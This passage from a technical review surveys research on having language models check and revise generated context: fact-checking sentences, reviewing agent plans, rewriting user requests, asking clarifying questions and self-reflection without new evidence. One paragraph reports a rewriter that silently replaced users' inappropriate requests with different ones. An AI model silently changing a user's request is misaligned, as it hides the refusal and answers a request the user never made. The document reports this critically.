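If six of ten equally weighted answers contradict a sentence, two support it and two leave it open, the sentence scores (6 + 0 + 1) / 10 = 0.7. A sentence that no other answer mentions scores 0.5, and the system also treats sentences with scores near 0.5 as suspect. It can therefore flag a correct but unusual detail, such as a small restaurant that only the author model mentions.

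On 198 graduate-level science questions, the procedure raised the accuracy of Claude 4 Sonnet from 71.7% to 75.8%, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 68.2% to 76.8%. Claude's gain disappeared when all ten answers came from Claude, and shrank to one point without the sentence-by-sentence corrections. With only three answers from the mixture of models, Claude's accuracy fell to 69.7%, below its original 71.7%. These comparisons suggest that the variety of models and the number of answers both matter, but the differences are small, since four points on 198 questions is eight answers. The full procedure also cost about 40 times as much as the original response.

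In a separate test of detection, Goel and colleagues compared the system's labels with human judgments of individual sentences. The system found 53% of the sentences with errors, but only 46% of the sentences it flagged contained an error, so a careful correction step is essential. It can also miss an error that all the models share, because their answers will then support the false sentence.

The experiments measured only the corrected response, and its quality is hard to judge. When Llama replaced Claude as the improver, the share of full responses that one automatic judge rated correct rose from 59.1% to 90.4%, but the share of correct final choices fell from 75.8% to 74.8%. The judge's ratings probably reflected something other than correctness, perhaps more complete explanations.

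### Reviewing a plan before acting on it

A plan is generated context for the agent that carries it out. *PreFlect* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has a reviewer check an agent's plan before the agent acts, since an agent can't always undo its actions. The reviewer, called the "reflector", is a separate agent that runs on the same underlying model. The model therefore reviews its own plan, but in a new conversation that includes the task, the plan, the list of available tools and a summary of earlier actions.

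The reflector first returns a verdict, PASS or FAIL. With a FAIL, it must name the error, quote the evidence and explain how the error would affect the task. It may flag at most two errors, and only ones serious enough to cause failure. It then rewrites the plan. If the agent later gets stuck, it can request a new plan, which the reflector also checks.

The reflector also receives a short list of common planning errors. To compile it, the researchers ran an agent three times on each of 100 questions and kept the 32 on which it both succeeded and failed. A model compared the successful and failed attempts and grouped the causes, and the researchers removed one group that was too specific. Three errors remained: failing to check an answer against every condition of the task, sticking with an unsuitable tool, and relying on a superficial reading of a source.

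GAIA is a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and several steps of reasoning. An agent using GPT-4.1 completed 46.1% of them without reflection and 58.2% with PreFlect. Two older reflection methods, Reflexion and Self-Refine, both reached 49.7% with the same agent and tools. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PreFlect raised the score from 50.3% to 59.4%. These scores are task completion rates, so they measure the effect of reviewed context more directly than a count of errors in the plans would.

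The GPT-4.1 agent scored 50.3% without the list of planning errors and 51.5% without the option to ask for a new plan. No version had new plans but no review, so we can't fully separate the gain from review from the gain from new plans. The list seems to matter a great deal, since a general request to criticise the plan added little to the baseline even when the agent could ask for new plans.

The reflector flagged a serious error in 74% of plans, and about two-thirds of those errors were failures to check a condition of the task. Either the plans were often poor or the reflector was too strict. The higher scores suggest that many revisions were useful, but some may have been unnecessary.

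### Adding external evidence

With external evidence, the reviewer doesn't have to know a fact, but it has to find a suitable source, decide whether the source covers the question, and compare the source with the generated context. *LLatrieval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of deciding whether sources cover a question. GPT-3.5 searched for documents, chose five, and judged whether they were enough to answer the question. If not, it described the missing information, searched for it, and chose again, for up to four rounds. The reviewer checked retrieved documents, not generated context, but the researchers measured the answers that followed.

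In the first round on ASQA, a set of questions with several short answers each, the model accepted the documents for 779 of 948 questions. Its responses to those questions contained 60.3% of the expected answers, compared with 41.0% for the 169 questions whose documents it rejected. After another search, the figure for the rejected cases rose to 44.3%. On questions that ask for a list, the score for the rejected cases rose from 10.1 to 17.7 out of 100. The model's verdicts therefore identified cases that needed help, although some of those questions may have been harder.

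On the list questions, choosing documents more carefully in the first round raised the overall score from 17.3 to 23.0, and the second search raised it only a little further, to 24.3. A reviewer that starts with a good source may not need many rounds.

LLatrieval checks whether the documents are sufficient, not whether they are true, so a document that lists last year's fares could pass. When reviewing a briefing, the reviewer should check its own source's date and scope before using that source to correct anything. If the source doesn't address a claim, the reviewer should treat the claim as unverified, not false.

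### Choosing how the review works

These procedures differ in what the reviewer may do, how much it reads at once, whether it sees the request, and when it stops.

A reviewer model can give a verdict on a passage or edit it, but a verdict has no effect unless something acts on it. Faulty text should usually be removed, because two experiments suggest that leaving it in place and warning the answering model works poorly. When Cheng and colleagues told models that the solution in the prompt was wrong, accuracy on most tests was still well below the level without that solution. When Weston and Sukhbaatar kept the original prompt beside the cleaned one, accuracy fell from 80.3% to 74.5%.

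The reviewer can delete an error or replace it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) includes a deletion-only prompt, under which the model must remove sentences it thinks are incorrect and may not add or change anything. A reviewer that follows this prompt can't introduce a new false fact, but it can delete a true one, and it leaves a gap where the answering model may need information. Replacement fills the gap and is safest when the reviewer has evidence for the new version. PreFlect revises a plan only if it fails review, which also leaves good text unchanged.

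A reviewer that judges a text as a whole can easily overlook one bad sentence. In a study by Goel and colleagues, a judge that assessed the entire response found 32% of the faulty responses, while one that assessed each sentence found 53%. But a reviewer that sees one claim at a time can't detect that two claims give different fares or that a total doesn't match its parts. A compromise is to show the reviewer all the claims and ask for a separate verdict on each. In the same study, a judge that worked this way found 74% of the faulty responses, although its alarms were right less often, 70% of the time instead of 84%.

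A reviewer needs to see the user's request to find omissions, invented conditions and statements with the wrong scope. But while it looks up an individual fact, it may be better to hide the request, or at least the draft, because a fact such as the fare from Porto doesn't depend on the user's budget.

Some checks against the request don't need a model. In *Ask Before You Answer* (2026), a model turns the request into a checklist, and ordinary code compares the checklist with the user's words. Each exclusion in the checklist must quote the words that justify it, and the code drops the exclusion if the user never wrote them. The code also removes demands for brevity when the user gave no sign of wanting a short answer. Rules like these can catch a condition that the author model invented, but word matching can't determine whether a rewritten request matches what the user meant. Omitted conditions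 are harder to find than invented ones because the reviewer has to recognise every condition in the request, including those the user expressed indirectly.

The reviewer can stop when the text passes, when it has used a fixed number of rounds, or when it has no new evidence to consult. LLatrieval combines the first two. Li and colleagues also tried replacing the model's verdict with a test of whether the documents contained the correct answers, which a real system couldn't use because it wouldn't know those answers. The final scores rose only slightly, from 57.7 to 58.1 on ASQA and from 24.3 to 25.2 on the list questions, so the model's own judgment was good enough for deciding when to stop.

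A stricter standard does not always help. When Li and colleagues had the model score documents from 0 to 10 and required at least 8, the answers on ASQA did not necessarily become more correct, partly because the collection contained nothing better. PreFlect addresses this problem by prompting the reflector to be lenient when the agent has already tried everything it can. Without such a rule, a reviewer could keep rejecting a text it cannot improve. Further rounds can also introduce errors, and useful details may disappear when a model repeatedly rewrites a long text.

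### Checking the Lisbon briefing

Chain-of-Verification can serve as the basis for reviewing the Lisbon briefing, with two additions: questions about the request, and access to the railway's price list. The reviewer first reads the request and lists its conditions. It then reads the briefing and writes an open question for each claim that could affect the plan. It answers every question in a separate call that shows the relevant source but not the briefing, and compares the results:

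| Question | Source | Answer | Briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long is the trip? | Request | Two days | Two days |
| What does the user want to avoid? | Request | Museums | Nothing listed |
| What is the return fare from Porto to Lisbon? | Price list | 70 euros | 30 euros |
| How many travellers does the 200 euros cover? | Request | Not stated | One |

The first line needs no change. For the second, the reviewer restores "no museums" and searches the briefing for anything that conflicts with it, such as a suggested walk that ends at a museum. If the reviewer added the condition but left the walk in, the answering model would receive contradictory instructions.

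Correcting the fare throughout reduces the money left for beds, meals and trams from 170 euros to 130. An open question works better here than "Is the return fare 30 euros?", which would show the model the wrong number again. If the price list covers only one-way tickets, or a different year, the reviewer should mark the fare as unconfirmed so that the answering model can allow for a higher one.

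The reviewer should have the system ask the user how many people are travelling. If that isn't possible, the reviewer should state in the briefing that one traveller is an assumption. It then rechecks the changed lines once and stops unless it finds a new conflict.

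## Does rewriting a user's request bring the answer closer to what they meant?

Rewriting a request tends to help when the conversation already contains what the latest message leaves out, and it can do harm when the rewriter has to guess. In request rewriting, the author model restates the user's request q, usually after reading the earlier conversation h, and the answering model M replies to the restated version c. Comparing M(h, c) with M(h, q), the same model's answer to the user's own words, tests whether the rewrite helps. The main study of real chatbot conversations doesn't include this comparison, but several tests on narrower tasks do.

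### Rewriting the requests of dissatisfied users

Sarkar and colleagues, from Microsoft and the University of Maryland, took English conversations of three or more turns from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and ChatGPT. They labeled each turn for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction and kept the conversations with at least one turn that showed dissatisfaction. They then narrowed these to about 4,900 conversations covering five common kinds of request: questions about software, technology and mathematics, and requests to write code or prose.

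For each request that had led to a disappointing reply, the rewriter read the conversation up to that point and worked through a fixed form:

1. It decided whether the request needed no change, some change or heavy rewriting.
2. It listed what to improve, such as clarity or specificity.
3. It wrote one or more new versions, which were supposed to keep the user's intent, and put the likeliest first.
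4. For each version, it stated whether it had added anything found in neither the request nor the conversation. If so, it listed the additions as assumptions and rated how important and how plausible each one was.

In different conversations, the rewriter assumed that the user wanted a step-by-step guide, that a story should continue in the same tone, or that the user had Excel 2016. A list of such assumptions would give a reviewer specific claims to check.

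Once the chatbot had answered the rewritten request, GPT-4o compared two endings of the conversation, one with the original request and its logged reply, the other with the rewritten request and the new reply. It saw them in random order and scored them on a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to wins, losses and ties for the new ending:

| Rewriter | Chatbot | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
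| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 79.6% | 19.1% | 1.3% |
| Ministral-3B | Ministral-3B | 42.6% | 56.7% | 0.6% |
| Ministral-3B | GPT-4o | 66.8% | 31.8% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B | 36.5% | 63.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | 58.9% | 40.5% | 0.6% |

With GPT-4o in both roles, the win rate ranged from 73.3% for prose writing to 86.8% for questions about technology. Most models also did better in longer conversations. GPT-4o-mini won 81.2% of comparisons in conversations with at least five turns and 68.2% in shorter ones, probably because the rewriter had more context to use.

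### Why the win rates don't isolate the rewriter

Each comparison set a new answer to the rewritten request against the logged answer to the original, so both the request and the answering model had changed. The win rate was 24 points higher when GPT-4o answered Ministral-3B's rewrites than when Ministral-3B answered them itself. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that small models can be effective rewriters, though they acknowledge that part of the gain comes from GPT-4o's strength as a chatbot. But GPT-4o might have won just as often by answering the users' original requests, and the study did not test this.

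The choice of conversations also favors the new answer, because every logged reply had disappointed its user. Even a second attempt by the same model at the same request would probably look better on average than the logged one.

With GPT-4o answering every time, the win rate ranged from 58.9% to 79.6% depending on which model had rewritten the request. The table doesn't show what the win rate would have been without rewriting, so it can't establish whether each rewriter helped. If GPT-4o would have won 60% of comparisons without rewriting, Ministral-3B's rewrites raised that by about seven points and Llama 3 8B's lowered it by about one. If it would have won 70%, both small rewriters did harm and only GPT-4o's own rewrites helped.

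The judge is another weakness. In the best result, GPT-4o rewrote the request, answered it and judged the answer, so any bias toward its own style would have raised the score. The new ending shown to the judge also included the rewritten request, so an answer could have scored well for matching the rewrite even if the user had meant something else.

To check GPT-4o's scores, five of the paper's authors scored a sample of 100 conversations, with at least two people scoring each. GPT-4o gave one of the two extreme scores in 82% of cases and never declared a tie. The people gave extreme scores in 12% of cases and ties in 23%, partly because they found it hard to compare two pieces of code by reading them. The researchers dropped the ties, which were the cases people found hardest to decide, and reduced the remaining scores to win or loss. On the remaining cases, GPT-4o and the people agreed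 moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

### What the rewrites changed

The same annotators compared each rewritten request with the original and rated how well it kept the user's intent. They rated 74 of the 100 rewrites as keeping it strongly, 21 as keeping it somewhat and 5 as doing worse. They judged intent only from the request and the conversation, because they could not ask the users what they had meant.

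Assumptions appeared in 74 of the 100 conversations, and 65% of those assumptions were rated very plausible. However, plausible assumptions did not clearly lead to better answers. An assumption can be right for most people who might send a request but wrong for the person who sent it.

Rewrites that only improved a request's structure or shortened it mostly kept the intent. Among the software requests, the rewrites that lost the intent were often attempts to make the request more specific or to state its goal. Such changes require the rewriter to add information, and it can add the wrong information.

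Some failures had little to do with vague requests. When a message began with an instruction such as "modify:", the rewriter sometimes carried out the instruction instead of rewriting the request. When users asked for explicit or otherwise inappropriate writing, the rewriter often substituted an acceptable request with a different aim, in one case a request for an interesting or humorous story. Unlike a refusal, a silent change doesn't tell users that the system won't do what they asked, and it gives them an answer to a request they never made.

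The remaining problem is that the model may guess what the user meant when it should ask. Early in a conversation, there is little evidence of what the user wants, so Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the model ask a follow-up question.

### Training a rewriter

The WildChat rewriters worked from a prompt alone. Researchers have also trained rewriters, either on people's preferences or on success at a task.

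In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) started from about 14,000 prompts, each with two responses, one of which people or another model had judged better. ChatGPT compared the two responses and rewrote the prompt to ask for the qualities of the better one. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to produce the rewritten prompt from the original.

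Unlike the WildChat study, this study had the same model answer both the original and rewritten versions of each prompt. GPT-4 judged the answers on four sets of instructions. When GPT-3.5 answered, the rewritten prompts' win rate exceeded their loss rate by an average of 22 percentage points. When GPT-4 answered, the average margin was 10 points, ranging from 2 to 28 across the sets. These models are now obsolete. The rewriter also learned what people in general prefer, which may differ from what a particular user meant. Cheng and colleagues report that rewriting made answers to open-ended instructions more comprehensive, which would not be an improvement for a user who wanted two sentences.

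*PRewrite* (Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues, 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a model that rewrites instructions. A second model answers questions using the rewritten instruction, and the rewriter's reward depends on how well those answers match the correct ones. Accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 29.9% to 53.6%, although the original instruction was just the word "SOLUTION", which left plenty of room for improvement. On questions from real searches, accuracy rose from 24.1% to 30.2%. The rewriter changed "Answer the question" to an instruction that included a 15-word limit, which suits a test that accepts only exact matches with short answers.

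PRewrite shows that a rewriter can learn to write instructions that score well on a test. It doesn't show whether rewriting preserves what a user meant, because it produces one instruction for a whole task and doesn't rewrite individual requests.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Putting People in LLMs' Shoes*, applied a similar reward to individual questions. Llama 3 8B wrote 100 versions of each training question and answered them all. The researchers scored the answers automatically and trained the rewriter to prefer versions that led to better answers than the original question. They then compared the original questions, the untrained model's rewrites and the trained model's rewrites.

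TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Mistral 7B's answers to the original questions had a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness of 0.823. The score was 0.767 when a model that was prompted but not trained for the task rewrote the questions, and 0.830 when a trained model rewrote them. Llama 3 8B scored 0.740 on the original questions, 0.757 with the untrained model's rewrites and 0.779 with the trained model's. On 50 medical questions, the untrained model's rewrites lowered the share of essential facts in both models' answers. Prompting a model to make a question clearer, without training it for the task, can therefore make answers worse, and an experiment would miss this if it didn't also test the original question.

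### Tests with a known target

Programming tasks provide a firmer test, because hidden tests define what the finished program should do. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, had three models write programs from original and rewritten task descriptions. In plain rewriting, the model decided whether a description was ambiguous and, if so, rewrote it to state the likeliest reading. The researchers' own system, SpecFix, based its rewrites on programs that it had run. The table gives the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests:

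| Model | Task set | Original | Plain rewriting | SpecFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | HumanEval+ | 87.8% | 84.8% | 92.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MBPP+ | 79.4% | 79.1% | 82.1% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | HumanEval+ | 84.4% | 83.3% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5 Coder | MBPP+ | 79.2% | 76.1% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | HumanEval+ | 82.0% | 80.1% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 78.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

In all six cases, plain rewriting lowered the pass rate and SpecFix raised it. SpecFix first has the model write 20 programs from the description and groups those that behave alike. It then checks each group against the input-output examples that nearly all the descriptions contain. It picks the largest group that passes or, if none passes, repairs a program from the largest group. The model then makes a small change to the description so that it fits the chosen program and rules out the rejected ones.

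In one description, the task was to remove "repeating" connections from a network. All 20 of DeepSeek's programs kept the first copy of each repeated connection, although the example showed that every copy should be removed. SpecFix added an instruction to keep only the connections that appear exactly once, and DeepSeek then wrote correct programs.

The examples are evidence of what the task's author meant, and the programs show how the model understood the description. Plain rewriting does not check the description against either. Jia and colleagues also had the model ask itself clarifying questions and answer them from the examples, but this changed pass rates by only about one point in either direction.

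Descriptions that one model rewrote with SpecFix usually helped other models too, but in three of twelve combinations the other model did worse with the rewritten versions.

In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting in conversations where the request arrives in pieces. They used instructions for coding, database, mathematics and other tasks that earlier researchers had split into parts, and a simulated user revealed one part per message. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% when it received the complete instructions and 48.5% when it received them in parts. The score rose to 72.6% when another model, called the mediator, first turned the transcript into one complete request.

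The mediator followed a few rules that a model had derived by comparing failed conversations with the complete instructions. One rule was to take facts only from the user's messages, which keeps the assistant's early guesses out of the new request. With GPT-4o-mini answering, an ordinary summary of the conversation raised the score from 53.6% to only 54.7%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

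Liu and colleagues divide the assistant's task into working out the intent and carrying it out. For a conversation C, a response R and the possible intents I:

- P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) × P(I | C), summed over all I

Rewriting can improve the chance that the system settles on the right intent. In this experiment the user had revealed every part of the instruction by the end, so the mediator only had to collect the parts. The simulated users also never corrected the assistant's wrong assumptions. Real users often would, so both the loss and the recovery may be smaller in practice.

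*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people had a known goal. Each of 1,893 participants saw a picture and tried to reproduce it with an image generator, in at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting every prompt. They scored the generated images by their similarity to the target, so scoring did not require a language model to infer what the person wanted.

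In a December 2023 experiment, participants wrote prompts to copy a picture. DALL-E 3 produced closer matches than DALL-E 2, but GPT-4's rewriting of the prompts erased 58% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning, and participants could not correct this because they didn't know a model was changing their words. Newer rewriters may follow instructions better. The task also penalised additions that someone with only a rough idea of what they want might welcome.

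*Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (2026) tested two ways of using background text, either rewriting the question with it in a separate call or putting it in the prompt. Rewriting worked better for factual questions, while more complex questions did better with the full text in the prompt.

### Measuring whether the intent survives

Many studies score the rewritten request instead of testing it against a known goal. In *From Token to Action* (2025), GPT-4o-mini rated how well rewritten search queries kept the original intent, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average stayed above 0.9 through as many as 16 rewrites. But a high average can hide a serious loss. A rewrite of the Lisbon request that omitted "no museums" would still match the original's destination, trip length, train and budget, and might well score highly.

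Scoring omissions and inventions separately is more informative than using a single score. In *ICR* (2025), three graduate students compared the first and last versions of 200 search queries that a model had rewritten repeatedly. They judged whether each query contained all the necessary information (completeness) and whether its content was right (factuality). Both improved in 61% of the queries. Another 9% became more complete but also picked up irrelevant or wrong material, and their search results got worse. In 2%, the model replaced correct information with incorrect information.

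Rewriting can also make a request more specific without bringing it closer to what the user meant. In *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote ambiguous questions, and a classifier judged 64% to over 86% of the rewrites fully specified. But the models were given the correct answers in their prompts, so they could work out what the asker meant. Without those answers, a model could write an equally specific question about the wrong league or year.

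M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, measured intent by hiding parts of it. They split a detailed description of an image into separate details, removed some, and turned the rest into a short request. An assistant asked a simulated user questions and then wrote the final prompt for the image generator. Each hidden detail i has an importance wᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 if the final prompt contains the detail and 0 if it doesn't:

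- recovered intent = Σ wᵢxᵢ / Σ wᵢ, summed over the hidden details

If the hidden details have weights of 0.9 and 0.3 and the assistant recovers only the first, the score is 0.9 / 1.2 = 0.75. This measures how much the assistant learned from its questions. However, the formula covers only hidden details, so it would miss a condition the user stated and the assistant dropped, such as "no museums". To catch that, the sum would have to include the stated details too.

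### Rewriting or asking

M R and colleagues also give a formula for when a question is worth asking. Let h be the conversation so far, a a possible question, o the user's reply, and U(y) the value of an outcome y to the user:

- value of asking = E[best expected U(y) after hearing o] − best expected U(y) from h alone

The first term averages over the replies the user might give. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the 200 euros for Lisbon covers one traveller and a 20% chance that it covers two. If a plan for the right number of travellers is worth 1 and any other plan is worth 0, guessing one traveller has an expected value of 0.8. Asking the user raises that to 1, so the question is worth 0.2, minus whatever trouble it causes them. A rewriter that works only from h cannot raise the expected value above 0.8, however well it phrases the request.

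Few experiments directly compare rewriting a request with asking the user questions first. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) tested short requests such as "Plan a vacation in Europe" on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and scored the answers out of 8. Answers to the original requests averaged 5.67. The average was 6.67 when the chatbot first asked one to three questions, and 7.50 when the researchers rewrote the request using a checklist that covered the model's role or rules, the purpose of the request and the format of the answer.

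People wrote the improved requests, and the same research team scored the answers. For the holiday, they added a budget, a travel style and food preferences, which a rewriting model would have had to invent. The result shows the value of a complete request from someone who knows what they want, but it is weak evidence that a model's rewrite would help. Claude did slightly better with questions than with the checklist, while Grok sometimes asked relevant questions and then strayed from the original task.

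Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined clarifying questions with rewriting in *Clarify-Then-Search*. They took 518 queries based on real searches on Baidu, the Chinese search engine, and removed conditions such as dates, places and criteria. One model read the shortened query and asked questions about it. Another played the user, answering only from the full query and replying "unknown" if the answer wasn't there. A rewriter then combined the shortened query with the answers, and an agent searched the web. The score was the weighted share of facts from an earlier search with the full query that the agent found again, with half credit for partly correct facts.

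The shortened queries scored 19.4 out of 100. Asking one question raised the score to 22.5–26.5, depending on which of seven models asked it, and asking three raised it to 26.2–28.3. The reply to 60–70% of the single questions was "unknown". Models often asked about a region when the full query didn't mention one, though a real user could probably have named one. No condition tested the rewriter without answers, so some of the gain may have come from rewording alone.

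Models rarely ask for clarification on their own. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answer it directly when they are just given the question. Retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) found similar behaviour in agents that search the web and write reports. Most often the agents didn't notice that a request lacked important details, and when they did, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

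Telling a model to ask clarifying questions doesn't solve the problem of unclear requests. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026), prompted models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Liu and colleagues prefer rewriting partly because users expect an immediate answer, even a provisional one. Clarifying questions can increase users' trust and confidence but also demand more thought from them, according to a review of earlier work in *Is That Clear?* (2026).

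Training can reduce that burden. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to ask questions that matter to a programming task and that users can probably answer. The model matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Asking more often either didn't improve performance further or lowered it, because the replies added irrelevant or unusable material to the context. M R and colleagues tested their trained assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. It helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained version did, with fewer questions and in less time.

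## Does reflection without new evidence make answers more accurate or more consistent?

Reflection without new evidence corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, and in many experiments the two effects nearly cancel out. It can also make a model's answers agree more often without making them more accurate. The model has only the request, any material that came with it and the earlier text, with no new evidence such as a user's reply, a price list or a test result. Most of the experiments concern finished answers, but a reviewer that rereads a briefing without external evidence is in the same position.

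### How the dispute began

In an early study, Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues reported an average gain of about 20 points over seven tasks. The content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT rewrote reviews to reverse their sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and 0 with none. GPT-4's score rose from 15 to 45 on a task that required writing sentences with 20 to 30 given concepts, probably because a missing concept is easy to spot on a second reading.

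The tiny gain in mathematics grew to more than five points when an outside source told the model that its current answer was wrong.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models struggled to correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that accuracy sometimes fell after they tried. In a survey of the field, Kamoi and colleagues (2024) found no study in which feedback from a prompted model had led to successful self-correction on general tasks. The successes came from reliable external feedback, large-scale training, or tasks unusually well suited to the method. They identified error detection as the main weakness, since other researchers had found that models could correct a mistake once shown where it was.

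Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula that helps to explain the mixed results. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of right answers that it damages. If the model revises every answer, then:

- change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × d

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, then revises all its answers, correcting 20% of the wrong ones and making 5% of the right ones wrong. It gains 4 points (20% of 20%) and loses 4 points (5% of 80%), so its accuracy stays the same. A model that starts at 95% would have to correct wrong answers at 19 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones to keep its accuracy the same. A strong model can therefore be fairly good at finding its mistakes and still gain nothing from revising every answer.

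### People and models revising the same answers

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared models with people on the same revision tasks. A person or a model first answered a question. They then saw the question again with an earlier answer, which could be their own, another person's or another model's, and decided whether to keep or change it. They received no other information.

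There were three tasks:

- *Film ratings:* read one of 908 film reviews and guess the rating from 1 to 10 that its writer gave. The score is the mean squared error, so lower is better.
- *Mathematics:* read a question, a selected answer that might be wrong, and four explanations, then choose the explanation that best supports the selected answer. There were 709 questions.
- *Order of events:* read a description of some events and answer a question about their timing. A language model marked the answers to these 250 questions.

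The mathematics task doesn't require solving the problem, so its results may not apply to ordinary mathematics. Four or five non-expert human annotators usually answered each question.

The table gives the scores before and after revision. Percentages are relative to the score before revision, and a minus sign always means the result got worse.

| Who answered | Film ratings (error) | Mathematics (accuracy) | Order of events (accuracy) |
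|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 (−5.1%) | 75.0% → 74.3% (−1.0%) | 45.6% → 46.4% (+1.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 (−11.5%) | 77.6% → 77.5% (0.0%) | 49.2% → 48.4% (−1.6%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 (−29.2%) | 82.9% → 81.5% (−1.7%) | 53.6% → 54.8% (+2.2%) |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 (−14.8%) | 80.1% → 78.7% (−1.8%) | 52.8% → 52.8% (0.0%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 (−8.4%) | 94.8% → 95.3% (+0.6%) | 53.6% → 52.0% (−3.0%) |
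| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 (+17.8%) | 83.0% → 88.0% (+6.0%) | 38.2% → 40.0% (+4.7%) |

Every model rated films less accurately after reflection, while its accuracy on the other two tasks changed little. People improved on all three tasks. They changed fewer answers than the models did, and a larger share of their changes helped.

People had more room to improve on film ratings. Even after revision, their average error was larger than the first-pass error of four of the five models. But room to improve can't explain the mathematics result, because people gained five percentage points despite starting slightly ahead of every model except DeepSeek-R1.

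Tao and colleagues also compared reflection with simply asking again, and found that seeing the earlier answer did not help most models. Each model answered the questions ten more times without seeing its earlier answer and ten times after seeing it. On film ratings, all five models did significantly worse when they saw the earlier answer. In mathematics, Claude did slightly worse and the other four showed no significant difference. On the order of events, Claude improved from 53.0% to 54.8%. The paper's table marks this gain as significant, but Tao and colleagues write that no model improved significantly.

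The wording of the prompt caused some of the harm. The second-pass prompt presented the earlier answer as "another annotator's", even when the model had written it, and told the model to agree or disagree. When models were instead told to revise a film rating only if they could identify a specific error, they made far fewer changes, and the ratings still got worse, but by less. This supports PreFlect's rule that a reviewer must name an error before changing anything, though the rule won't stop every harmful change.

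The main experiment used models from 2024 and early 2025. In an appendix, Tao and colleagues repeated the mathematics task five times with two newer models. After reflection, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's from 84.2% to 83.1%. Both declines are small, and GPT-5-mini's is within the variation between its runs. Stronger models may still behave differently on other tasks.

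### Finding an error and correcting it

In mathematics, the models were about 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, so they could detect some of their mistakes. For film ratings, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6, so they could hardly distinguish wrong ratings from right ones.

Tao and colleagues separated finding an error from correcting it by telling the models whether each mathematics answer was right or wrong, without revealing the correct choice. A model that dropped its wrong answer and guessed at random among the three remaining choices would be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% of its wrong answers, Claude 37.2% and GPT-4o 33.4%. Mistral and Llama corrected only about 17%, which is worse than random guessing among the remaining choices.

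All five models were between 1.1 and 7.4 points more accurate with this information than after unaided reflection. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers unchanged. The models kept 97% to 99.9% of their right answers when told that those answers were right. A model that reviews context could get part of this benefit from any reliable sign that a passage is correct, even if the model is poor at writing corrections.

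The researchers then had every model revise answers from the other models and from people, and had people revise the models' answers. For each pairing, they subtracted the share of harmful changes from the share of helpful ones. People's revisions helped or did no harm in nearly every pairing, even when the models had given better film ratings than people had. Models almost always made other models' ratings worse. They usually improved people's ratings, but those had larger errors to begin with, so moving them towards a model's typical rating would reduce the error even if the model didn't understand what was wrong. In mathematics, only DeepSeek-R1, by far the strongest of the five models, improved answers from most sources.

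These comparisons suggest that better first answers would not make the models better at revising. They also give little reason to choose a reviewer just because it is a different model, since the reviewer that helped in mathematics was also the most accurate one.

Repeated reflection didn't help either. In mathematics, the researchers tried up to five rounds, in which a model reread its latest answer, two of its own answers, or another model's answer. Nearly all the change came in the first round. Seeing another model's answer helped only if that model was stronger, and the gain did not continue in later rounds.

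### Does rereading add any information?

Tao and colleagues explain these results with an argument from information theory. They argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty about the true answer by rereading its first answer unless it also receives information from outside.

One can spell out the reasoning as follows. A model produces ŷ₁ from the question, its parameters θ and some random sampling. The random part has no connection with the truth, so an ideal reasoner that already had x and θ would learn nothing about Y from ŷ₁. If H stands for the uncertainty that remains, then:

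- H(Y | x, θ, ŷ₁) = H(Y | x, θ)

In the Lisbon example, a model that wrote "30 euros" because it learned an old fare in training can't get the new fare by rereading what it wrote.

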